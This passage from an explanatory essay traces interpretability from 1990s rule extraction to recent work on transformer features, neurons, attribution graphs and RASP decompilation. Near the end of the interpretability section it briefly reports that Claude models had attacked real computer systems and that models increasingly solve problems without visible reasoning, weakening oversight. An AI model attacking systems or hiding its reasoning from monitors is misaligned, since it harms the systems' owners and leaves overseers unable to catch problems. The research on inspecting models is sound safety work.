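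An average can also hide a rare but serious fault. In the pneumonia project, the dangerous pattern concerned patients with asthma. If few patients have asthma, a node for them has a low reach, and TREPAN may use up its 15 nodes before adding it. The tree could then have high fidelity but contain no test for asthma. The researchers could have tested the network on pairs of patients who differed only in whether they had asthma, but they would first have had to suspect that asthma was a problem.

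### Proving a rule

In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Sebastian Thrun, then at the University of Bonn, aimed to extract rules certain to be true of the network. His method, validity interval analysis, gives each unit an interval within which its value must lie. To test a rule, the method assumes that the rule's conditions hold and its conclusion is false, then uses linear programming to narrow the intervals layer by layer, both forward and backward. If no possible value remains for some unit, the assumption is impossible and the rule is proved.

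A reader can try the method by hand on the two-equation network that decided whether to order a lumbar puncture. One rule to check is that a patient with no fever never gets the test, however stiff the neck is on a scale from 0 to 1. With fever at 0, the input to the hidden unit is at most 3.9 − 6.0 = −2.1, so h is at most 0.11. The network orders the test only if y exceeds 0.5, which requires h to exceed 3.5/7.2, or about 0.49. No value of h satisfies both limits, which proves the rule for every degree of stiffness, tested or not, without requiring an interpretation of h.

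Thrun applied the method to a network that had learned how the joint angles of a robot arm determine the position of its tip. Some positions were unsafe because the arm would hit the table. One rule stated that the arm was safe if two of its joints stayed below certain angles, and this rule alone covered 17.1% of all configurations. The remaining cases required far more rules:

| Number of rules | Share of configurations covered |
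|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

The boundary between safe and unsafe positions is curved, but each rule describes a flat-sided box, so no finite number of boxes can fill the space exactly. The proofs also concern only the network, so if the network mispredicts where the arm will go, a proved rule can still send the arm into the table. Thrun doubted that a compact set of rules could describe every network accurately, and wrote that networks "are their own best description".

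### Good rules or true descriptions

Zhou argues that researchers had been pursuing two incompatible goals, accuracy and fidelity to the network. When a network gives the wrong answer for a test case, the extracted rules cannot both match that answer and be correct. Rules with 100% fidelity can only be as accurate as the network, yet many researchers had reported with satisfaction that their rules were more accurate than the networks they came from.

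Zhou's solution is to separate rule extraction *using* networks from rule extraction *for* networks. The first uses the network as a tool for producing an accurate, readable system, so fidelity doesn't matter, while the second aims to understand the network, so accuracy doesn't matter. Zhou regards the first as the field's main goal. On this view, Towell and Shavlik were right to value their promoter rules more highly for leaving out the network's errors, provided that biologists use the rules and discard the network.

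The conflict affects only the cases the network gets wrong, which may be a small share of the total. But these are the cases an inspector most needs to know about if the network itself will be used. Reporting fidelity separately for the network's right and wrong answers, as Towell and Shavlik did, is therefore much more informative than reporting a single figure.

Replacing the network with the rules also solves the problem of repair. A hospital could edit the rules as it could MYCIN's, and the edits would take effect. If the network stays in use, changing an extracted rule changes only the description of the network. The drawback of replacing the network is lower accuracy. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, the trees were 1.4 to 3 percentage points less accurate than the networks.

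### Too long to read, too hard to check

Towell and Shavlik answered the complaint that extracted rule sets were too long by pointing out that even SUBSET's 300 or so rules were fewer than those in many hand-built expert systems. XCON, for example, had thousands. The comparison is fair on size, but XCON's maintainers found the system hard to understand even though they could consult the people who had written its rules, and SUBSET's rules have no human author to consult. Limiting the length of the description, as TREPAN does, keeps it readable but makes it less faithful to the network.

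A more recent objection is that extracted rules are hard to check. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, studies networks of ReLU units, a now common type that outputs its total input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Wurm proves that deciding whether a given rule holds for such a network is co-NP-complete. Roughly, this means that a single counterexample can quickly show that a rule is false, but no known method can confirm every true rule in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The result covers ordinary if-then rules, N-of-M rules, rules about weighted sums of inputs, and rules such as "more of this input never lowers that output".

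In the proof, Wurm turns a logic puzzle, given as a set of conditions, into a network whose output reaches 1 only if some combination of true and false values satisfies every condition. The rule "the output always stays below 1" is then true exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A fast way to check every such rule would therefore be a fast way to solve a famously hard class of puzzles.

Checking rules against one another is also hard. For most of these types, Wurm shows that it is co-NP-hard (at least as difficult as the problems above) to decide whether a set of rules is free of contradictions, or whether it leaves any output undetermined. Wurm also proves that a finite, consistent set of if-then, weighted-sum or N-of-M rules can determine a network's output completely only if that output is the same for every input. For any other network, someone could alter the function slightly without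 breaking a rule. However, this theorem concerns exact numerical outputs, and an inspector who only wants a yes-or-no answer can tolerate small changes in the number behind it.

The results on complexity describe the worst case. Thrun's method proved useful rules about a small network, and a particular large network may be easier to check than one designed to encode a puzzle. Similar difficulties also arise without networks. ONCOCIN's tables doubled in size with every added condition, and Zhou cites a 1996 result by Golea that learning rules directly from data is in many cases NP-hard, just like extracting them from a network. So expert systems had no easy method of checking either. But rule extraction couldn't provide a general way to confirm that a rule such as "asthma never lowers the predicted risk" was true of a large network.

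### Larger networks

Work on rule extraction peaked in the 1990s and then declined. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, trace this history in 89 papers that describe 81 distinct methods. They suggest that the decline may have reflected a general loss of interest in neural networks, so the field had already shrunk before networks became really large. It picked up again when interest in explaining networks revived, but most of the existing methods had been designed for networks with no more than three hidden layers. (Their review leaves out other kinds of network, such as the recurrent ones from which researchers had extracted automata, and rule extraction from transformers has since become a subject of its own.)

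Large networks cause different problems for different methods. Searching the links into each unit takes exponentially longer as the number of links grows. Errors in one layer's rules can also accumulate in the next, as Thrun had warned. Pedagogical methods scale much better because they use only the network's answers, and El Mekkaoui and colleagues consider them the most suitable for deep networks. But their rules still have to refer to the inputs, so a doctor who understands a rule about fever could not make sense of one about the brightness of 40 pixels.

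Only three of the 81 methods explain a single decision, as MYCIN's HOW command did, rather than the whole network. A typical method of this kind generates cases similar to the one being explained, gets the network's output for each, and fits a small tree to the results. The tree only has to be right about similar cases, so it can be much simpler than a description of the whole network. But it still only imitates the network, and a different choice of similar cases could produce a different explanation.

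A more basic problem with the decompositional methods was that they assume each hidden unit is either on or off and stands for a concept people would recognise. KBANN's networks came close to meeting this assumption because Towell and Shavlik had built them from rules. In a network with distributed representations, even an accurate rule for one unit describes a mixture of concepts. El Mekkaoui and colleagues suggest that the right terms for describing such a network may be patterns of activity across groups of units. To write rules in those terms, researchers would first have to find the patterns and work out what they represent.

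## Explaining networks by features and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability starts by searching for those patterns. A feature is a property of the input or the task that a network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations (the values of its units). The directions for meningitis and influenza in the two-unit example are features of this kind. A circuit is a set of connected features or units that together carry out an identifiable computation. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues that compared mechanistic interpretability to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

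Rule extraction aims to find rules that match a network's outputs. For a network that has learned to add two numbers, the rule "the output is the sum of the inputs" has a fidelity of 100%, but anybody could have written it without looking inside the network. A mechanistic account has to describe the steps between input and output. Researchers test it by changing something inside the network and checking whether the output changes as the account predicts.

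### The parts of a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the two kinds of layer that then process these lists. Attention layers move information between token positions. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers work on each position separately, using hidden units called neurons.

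Each layer adds its results to the list at that position. The list is therefore a running total, called the residual stream, which every later layer can use. After the last layer, the network converts the total at the final position into a score for each possible next token.

### Adding numbers on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that adds whole numbers modulo 113. Sums wrap around like the hours on a clock, starting again from 0 at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Each of the 113 numbers is a separate token, and nothing in the input indicates that 6 comes after 5.

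The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got these right but still did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on new pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this late improvement grokking.

The trained network turned out to add by rotation. Picture the 113 numbers spaced evenly around a dial. To add 100 and 20, turn the hand 100 steps and then another 20. It passes the top once and stops at 7. The cosine and sine of the hand's angle fix its position, and school trigonometry gives the formulas for combining two turns:

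```
w = 2πk/113

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)
```

The network's first set of weights turns a and b into cosines and sines. The attention and MLP layers combine these according to the first two identities. The output weights then apply the third identity to every possible answer c. The result reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero, which happens only when c is the correct sum.

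The whole number k, the frequency, sets how far the hand moves at each step. This network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With just one, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. For 100 + 20 at frequency 14, the correct answer, 7, scores 1 and the wrong answer 15 scores 0.998. Adding the scores from all five frequencies with equal weight gives 7 a total of 5 and 15 a total of 1.4.

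Nanda and colleagues found the identities in the network's neuron activity. At frequency 14, one pattern of activity came out as 44.6·cos(wa)·cos(wb) − 43.6·sin(wa)·sin(wb). The identity for cos(w(a + b)) requires the two coefficients to be equal, and they nearly are. A single multiple of cos(w(a + b)) accounts for 93% of the variation in that pattern. For 433 of the 512 individual neurons, a simple formula with one frequency explained more than 85% of the variation.

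The stronger evidence came from replacing or deleting parts of the network. Its loss, a measure of error, was originally a minute 0.00000024.

| Change to the network | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | Rises by 3% |
| Delete everything in the output scores except the five frequencies | Falls by 70% |
| Keep only the ten directions of neuron activity that the account predicts | Falls by 50% |
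| Delete those ten directions | Rises to 5.27, worse than guessing |

Deleting what the account included destroyed the network's ability to add, while deleting everything else made the network slightly better, presumably because the rest was mostly noise.

The account also showed how the rotation circuit developed during training. Between roughly 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the circuit formed steadily while the network's performance on new pairs barely changed, so someone comparing only inputs and outputs would have missed the circuit's development.

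This is about as complete as an explanation of a trained network gets, and it took a lot of work by hand on a network with a single simple task. It also required the right mathematical description. Networks that had learned to multiply modulo a prime looked much messier, with every frequency in use. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this was because researchers had analysed them with a tool suited to addition. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so these numbers can be multiplied by adding their exponents. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. The multiplying network is also neat when described in terms of these exponents, and it multiplies by adding them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that other training settings can produce other mechanisms for the same arithmetic.

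### More concepts than neurons

A network needs only a handful of features to do modular addition, but a language model has to represent a vast number of concepts, such as Texas and sarcasm, and probably more than it has neurons. It could do so by superposition, in which the directions for different concepts overlap.

Suppose a third disease, pneumonia, has to share the two units that already encode meningitis and influenza. There is no room for a third direction at right angles to the others, but three directions fit if they are 120 degrees apart:

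```
meningitis   ( 1.0,   0.00)
influenza    (−0.5,   0.87)
pneumonia    (−0.5,  −0.87)
```

To read a disease's strength, a later unit multiplies the two activations by the numbers in that disease's row and adds the products. For a patient with only meningitis, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU units output 0 for a negative total, so they would correctly give 1, 0 and 0. A patient with meningitis and influenza, both at strength 1, has activations of (0.5, 0.87). The readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both diseases appear at half strength. If all three diseases are present at strength 1, their directions cancel and both activations are zero.

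The benefits of superposition outweigh its drawbacks when the concepts rarely occur together, which is true of most concepts. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a toy network that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, trained to represent 400 features with only 30 neurons.

Superposition makes individual neurons hard to interpret. In the example, the first unit is positive for one disease and negative for two others, so its value alone has no clear meaning. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to things that seem unrelated. A well-known case is a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. For several years, superposition was the leading explanation for such neurons.

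### Sparse autoencoders

If a model's concepts overlap, one remedy is to train a second network to separate them. A sparse autoencoder takes the activations x from one place in the model and tries to rebuild them from a few directions in a large dictionary, which it learns at the same time:

```
f = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)          strengths of the features
x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec                reconstruction of x

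loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the strengths f)
```

The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with each active feature, so training favours descriptions that use few features. λ sets the balance between the two parts. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, with a fixed length of 1. Researchers then read passages in which a feature is strongly active and give it a name, such as "Texas".

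The two parts of the loss conflict even in the simplest case. Suppose only one feature is present, with a true strength of 0.8, and λ is 0.2. The loss is (0.8 − f)² + 0.2f, which is smallest when f is 0.7. The remaining 0.1 is residual error, a part of the model's activity that no feature describes. Later designs reduced this bias, but real autoencoders always leave some residual error, which may contain something the model depends on.

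The penalty can also favour concepts the model doesn't use. The patient with both meningitis and influenza had activations of (0.5, 0.87). Describing them with the two disease features incurs a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with an extra feature pointing in that direction could describe them with that feature alone, for a penalty of λ. If the two diseases often occur together, training may therefore produce a "meningitis with influenza" feature, even if the model represents the diseases separately.

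The whole approach assumes that features combine by addition, so that a concept twice as strong moves the activations twice as far in the same direction. According to a note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, some features may need more than one dimension, and most existing methods could accommodate them. But if features did not combine by addition at all, according to the note, researchers would have to start again.

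By 2024 Anthropic had moved from studying a one-layer model to studying Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial product, and had found a great many features that people could name. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results from trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Detectors built from autoencoder features did worse than a linear probe, which is a single weighted sum of the activations fitted to labelled examples. The gap mattered most on kinds of prompts that were absent from the training examples. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

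This was a serious setback, because features that matched the model's real concepts should have worked especially well on unfamiliar prompts. The test did favour the probe in one respect, since fitting a probe requires knowing what to look for, whereas an autoencoder can find a concept nobody thought of.

### From Dallas to Austin

A list of features is a vocabulary, and it doesn't explain how a model reaches an answer. For that, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built attribution graphs, which trace how features affect one another while the model processes one particular prompt. In their introductory example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to finish a sentence about the capital of the state that Dallas is in, and it correctly supplied "Austin". A person would take two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.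 The researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They ran the prompt through the model and recorded the activations.
2. They replaced the MLP neurons with the features of a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It reproduces what the MLP layers compute and, in this case, had 30 million features.
3. They added error nodes, which supply whatever the features fail to reproduce. They also copied the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, from the original run. The copy then matched the original model on this prompt.
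4. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the score for "Austin", and deleted the features and connections that contributed little.
5. They labelled the remaining features by looking at other texts that activated them, and put features with related meanings and similar roles into groups by hand.

In simplified form, the main paths were:

```
Dallas  --> Texas ---------> say Austin --> "Austin"
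capital --> say a capital -> say Austin
Dallas  -------------------> say Austin
```

"Say Austin" is a label for features that make the model more likely to produce the word "Austin". The first two paths amount to two-step reasoning, with Texas as an intermediate conclusion that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. At the same time, the model used the third path, a shortcut from Dallas directly to Austin.

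The graph describes the copy, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it against the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. In the most convincing test, they used a second prompt about Oakland to find the features that stood for California. Then they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

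When researchers intervene on a feature, the change in the model's answer is better evidence about the graph's accuracy than the changes in other features. The intervention holds the earlier layers at fixed values, which forces some of the internal effects to match the graph even if the graph is wrong.

The researchers applied the same method to a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing those features and adding one for "green" changed the likely last word only when the researchers did it at the line break. The model had apparently chosen candidate rhymes in advance. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, and could not tell whether the model had made no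 plan in the other half or the transcoder had failed to capture it.

When a doctor typed HOW into MYCIN, the answer, like an attribution graph, showed an intermediate conclusion and what it rested on. But MYCIN displayed the rule it had actually run. An attribution graph uses features from a substitute network, people choose its labels and groups, and its error nodes have no interpretation. The graph also can't show why the model drew on one word rather than another, because its attention patterns are copied from the model.

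Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, whereas a rule trace was available for every MYCIN consultation. They chose their published examples from the successes, and even those captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### Making the weights sparse

If tangled connections cause most of the trouble, another option is to train a model without them. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). They trained small transformers on computer code while forcing nearly all the weights to zero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

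One task was to close quoted text in a program with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for this task is small enough to describe in full. Two neurons in an early layer turn the opening mark into two signals, one for the presence of a quotation mark and one for its type. A later attention step uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the model's output.

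That is close to a production rule, and a programmer could check it. But such models need far more computing power than ordinary models of the same ability. Training a readable model from scratch also doesn't help people who have to inspect models already in use.

### Returning to single neurons

Researchers had turned to autoencoders because they believed that neurons were too tangled to interpret. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) suspected that neurons seemed tangled partly because researchers had measured in the wrong place. An MLP layer first computes a value for each neuron, then mixes these values into the sums it adds to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons had used the sums, whereas Arora and colleagues used the individual neuron values.

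They tested this on verb agreement, for example whether "The athlete that the managers" should continue with "like" or "likes". In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, circuits built from the neurons' own values were about a hundred times smaller than circuits built from the mixed sums. With a better method of picking neurons, about 200 preserved almost all of the model's preference for the right verb when the researchers fixed every other neuron at its average value. The neuron circuits were as small as those built from autoencoder features, and they had no error nodes because they involved no approximation.

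Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas question on a version of Llama tuned for conversation. Their program picked out 257 neurons, from which they chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in a different company's model: Dallas, Texas, state, capital, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the strength of any group except "state" altered the model's answer in the expected way. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting just one neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

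A person still picked the 23 neurons, and 257 neurons are a lot to read through for one question about Texas. The same team's later system, *ADAG* (2026), groups the neurons and writes the descriptions automatically.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that the field misread its own early evidence. Cammarata had helped produce some of that evidence, including the only published circuit that appeared to show an image network storing a car in unrelated dog neurons. Superposition would require a later neuron to read the combination back out, and Cammarata points out that none does. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now explains the cat-and-car neuron as responding to a V shape that cats and cars share.

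Cammarata proposes instead that a neuron first detects one feature and comes to detect related ones as it learns. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last of these would call the neuron polysemantic.

The essay's main figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A neuron in such a model can take positive or negative values, and Cammarata counts each sign, or pole, separately. Roughly 90% of the poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable.

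Those two percentages come from different models, tools and definitions, so most of the increase can't be attributed to the neurons themselves. The 90% figure also depends on how weak an activation must be for an inspector to ignore it. One neuron activates most strongly for the *Titanic*, but also activates more weakly for other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges this and calls the essay a working hypothesis. In the *Media Monitor* summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch.

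The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer measurements, although they come from one model. The researchers used agents (AI programs that carry out experiments) to write a short description of what each neuron does. Given only a description, a second program could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That task is fairly easy, so a harder test is more informative. The researchers switched a neuron off and replaced it with values that a program had guessed from its description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They concede that some neurons are polysemantic.

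Anthropic published its own study on November 23. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. It uses the J-lens, a way to read out the concepts a model represents in its intermediate layers (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, *Circuits Updates*, 2026). The J-lens averages, over many positions in texts, how small changes at a given layer affect what comes later.

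One neuron in Llama makes the word "John" more likely in response to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking software John the Ripper and one about the author of a Gospel. In a rule base, this would simply be two rules with the same conclusion. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

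*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tests whether readable neurons are useful. Neurons that Shone and Dunlap selected without labelled examples usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but not as well as trained classifiers. They were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour.

### How much a person would have to read

A short description works fairly well for most of the language-model neurons that researchers examined in 2026, at least when the neurons are strongly active. Most researchers had come to believe, much as Smolensky did of networks in 1988, that single units in these models were unreadable, but that belief was too strong. The 2026 finding is closer to what Rumelhart and colleagues saw in 1986, when single hidden units in the family-tree network encoded a person's nationality or generation.

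Ramsey and colleagues' argument about beliefs has held up better. They could not find the fact that fish have eggs in any particular part of their network, and Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be spread out and still be readable. Ramsey and colleagues had not been able to show this in their small network.

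Being able to read individual neurons is not enough to make a model readable, because there are so many of them. Tigges and colleagues found that they could switch off the weakest 92.2% of the tested neurons for each token while raising the loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models of different sizes and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number of neurons needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

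Most of those neurons matter little to any one question, and a circuit for a specific behaviour can be far smaller, like the Dallas circuit. Still, XCON's maintainers struggled with 6,200 rules even though they could read each one. *Media Monitor* also quotes Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

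Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to break models down completely into parts that people can understand. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains that over the previous year the team had moved substantially toward work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write is becoming a less reliable way to catch problems. Another was that Claude models had attacked real computer systems, and investigators needed to know why.

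## Turning transformers back into rules and programs

An attribution graph explains one answer to one prompt, whereas MYCIN's Rule 037 applied to any patient who met its conditions. A doctor could therefore predict what the program would conclude about a new patient. Several groups have recently tried to extract similarly general statements from transformers, either as rules about words or as short computer programs.

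### Rules about words

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Its attention layers contain 144 heads, which work separately. At each position in a text, a head divides its attention among the tokens so far, in shares that add up to 1, and copies information from each token in proportion to its share. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each head's output and looked for rules that predict when its features become active. They found three types:

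| Type of rule | Example | How the head produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | Active at "then" if "If" came earlier | "then" attends to "If", which promotes the feature |
| Absence | Active at "com" if "://" came earlier, unless "twitter" has also appeared | "twitter" draws attention away from "://" |
| Counting | More active when "games" has appeared several times | The head spreads its attention widely, so repeated mentions add up |

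In the absence rule, "twitter" suppresses the feature mainly by taking attention away from "://", the token that promotes it. In the network's weights, "://" has a score of 0.119 for the feature, while "twitter" has a nearly neutral score of −0.007. To use made-up percentages, suppose "com" gives 80% of its attention to "://" in an ordinary web address. The feature then receives 0.8 × 0.119 = 0.095. If "twitter" takes 60% of the attention and leaves 30% for "://", the feature receives only 0.3 × 0.119 − 0.6 × 0.007 = 0.032.

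Someone who labelled this feature from the passages that activate it most strongly would see a list of web addresses and conclude that it marks the end of one. They would miss the exception, because an address containing "twitter" doesn't activate the feature strongly enough to appear in the list. Counting rules are easy to miss for a similar reason. The top passages all mention "games" repeatedly, so a reader may not realise that a single mention has much less effect.

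Friedman and colleagues tested whether distractors such as "twitter" suppress features by putting one in front of passages that contained the right pattern. Activation fell, and it fell further as they added more copies. By a rough estimate, over a quarter of first-layer features had a distractor, and distractors were more common in higher layers.

About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features fairly well, though the descriptions were worse in higher layers. But the test was lenient, because the rules only had to distinguish the passages that activated a feature most strongly from random passages that did not activate it at all. Few random passages contain "://" followed by "com", so a rule that ignored the "twitter" exception would score almost as well. The researchers acknowledge that the test is better at detecting rules that miss cases than rules that apply too widely.

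These rules also predict a feature inside the network, not the model's answer. Their conditions are words in the first layer, but in later layers they are other features, which need descriptions of their own.

### A programming language for transformers

A list of rules is an awkward way to describe a procedure such as sorting. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed a small programming language called RASP whose operations match what a transformer can do. This RASP program reverses a text:

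```
flip    = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

For the input "hey", the indices are 0, 1 and 2, and length − indices − 1 gives 2, 1 and 0. The `select` operation therefore matches the first position with the last, the middle with itself, and the last with the first. Then `aggregate` fetches the letters from the matched positions, which gives "yeh". If a position has several matches, `aggregate` averages their values.

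Together, these two operations do what an attention head does. RASP also has element-wise operations, such as adding 1 to every number in a list, which handle each position separately, as an MLP layer does. RASP has no loops whose number of iterations depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

*Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights, much as KBANN turned rules into a network. Recovering a program from a trained network is harder, because the network may not contain a short one.

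### Decompiling a trained network

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, published a method for doing this in February 2026. It applies to small transformers built like GPT-2 and works as follows:

1. Rewrite the whole network as a program in a dialect of RASP. Each path that information can take through the network gets its own variable, usually expressed in terms of tokens and positions instead of hidden units.
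2. Delete as many lines as possible while the program still agrees with the network.
3. Where possible, replace the remaining tables of weights with simple operations from a library, such as "these two tokens are equal".

The first step is exact if the network's layer normalisation, which rescales the activations, can be replaced by a fixed linear operation. The resulting program can be far too long to read. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string, it had 16,201,616 lines, which pruning reduced to three. A one-layer network trained on the same task started with a 56-line program and ended up with an equivalent three-line one.

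Another network learned to recognise correctly nested brackets up to four deep, written as "a" for an opening bracket and "b" for a closing one. At each step, it had to indicate which symbols could come next. Huang and colleagues recovered this program:

```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1     = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1    = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
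```

The first line selects nothing in particular, so it averages over the whole string so far. The result is the share of the string taken up by each symbol, including a marker at the start. The second line compares these shares, and the last two turn the result into a yes or no for each symbol. The comparisons amount to three rules:

```
IF share(a) − share(b) < 4 × share(start marker), THEN "a" may come next.
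IF share(a) > share(b), THEN "b" may come next.
IF share(a) = share(b), THEN the string may end.
```

The start marker is there because an average doesn't contain a count. The marker occurs exactly once, so its share shows how much each occurrence of a symbol adds to the average. After four opening brackets, "a" has a share of 0.8 and the marker has 0.2. The first rule requires the share of "a" to be less than four times the marker's share, but the two are equal, so the network doesn't allow a fifth opening bracket.

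These rules are as readable as MYCIN's, but they aren't written in the program. Its second line is still a function with learned weights, which the researchers interpreted by looking at its output for sample inputs.

A decompilation counted as successful if the program matched the network on at least 90% of inputs. To match on an input, it had to agree at every position that counted in training, which is a strict form of fidelity. For each task, the researchers used the network that coped best with longer inputs:

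| Type of task | Decompiled, if the network coped with longer inputs | Decompiled, if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | 8 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 9 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

### Short programs and longer inputs

The researchers trained the networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens, then tested them on inputs of up to 150. Passing this test should be related to having a short program. Nothing in the bracket program depends on the length of the string, so a network that runs it should handle 150 symbols as well as 50. A network that has learned shortcuts for short strings may not work on longer ones.

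*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) used a restricted version of RASP to study which tasks transformers can still do on inputs longer than those they were trained on. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) found that the tasks on which transformers succeeded with longer inputs were those that had a program in a related language, C-RASP. This showed only that suitable programs existed, but Huang and colleagues provided more direct evidence that trained networks run them.

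The connection is not exact. The method decompiled the networks for brackets nested up to two, four and twelve deep, but not the one for three, although that network handled longer strings perfectly. Three levels seem unlikely to require a fundamentally messier algorithm than four. The network did not meet the method's layer normalisation condition, so the failed decompilation may reflect the method's requirements more than the absence of a short program.

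The results also depend partly on a network's random starting weights. The researchers trained ten copies of a network, each with different starting weights, to copy strings without repeated symbols. Seven handled longer inputs, and the researchers decompiled seven. On another copying task, all ten handled longer inputs, but only seven could be decompiled. The recovered programs often varied less between copies than the circuits they came from. For example, ten networks that found the most frequent character had seven different pruned circuits, but all ten produced the same program.

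The theory also has gaps. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive account of length generalisation, but discusses a family of parity problems where C-RASP seems to overpredict it. A transformer might eventually generalise on these problems, but only after training on an astronomically large sample.

A short program is useful to an inspector because it predicts what the network will do with inputs nobody has tried. But the method can't decompile most networks that fail on unfamiliar inputs, which are the ones that most need inspection. Huang and colleagues looked at six networks that were almost perfect on short inputs but poor on long ones. When they required a program to match the network only on short inputs, they could then decompile three of the six. The other three didn't yield a short program even for short inputs.

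### Training a network to become code

The Discrete Transformer, introduced in *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, January 2026), avoids this problem by restricting what the network can learn. It builds on *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), which trained transformers that can be converted directly into programs.

The Discrete Transformer stores each result separately, like a variable in a program, rather than in a residual stream, where concepts can overlap. An attention head can only fetch a value from one position. All other calculation takes place in tiny networks that usually read just two variables each. Early in training, the heads and tiny networks can read blends of several values, but the training procedure gradually reduces the blending until each reads specific values.

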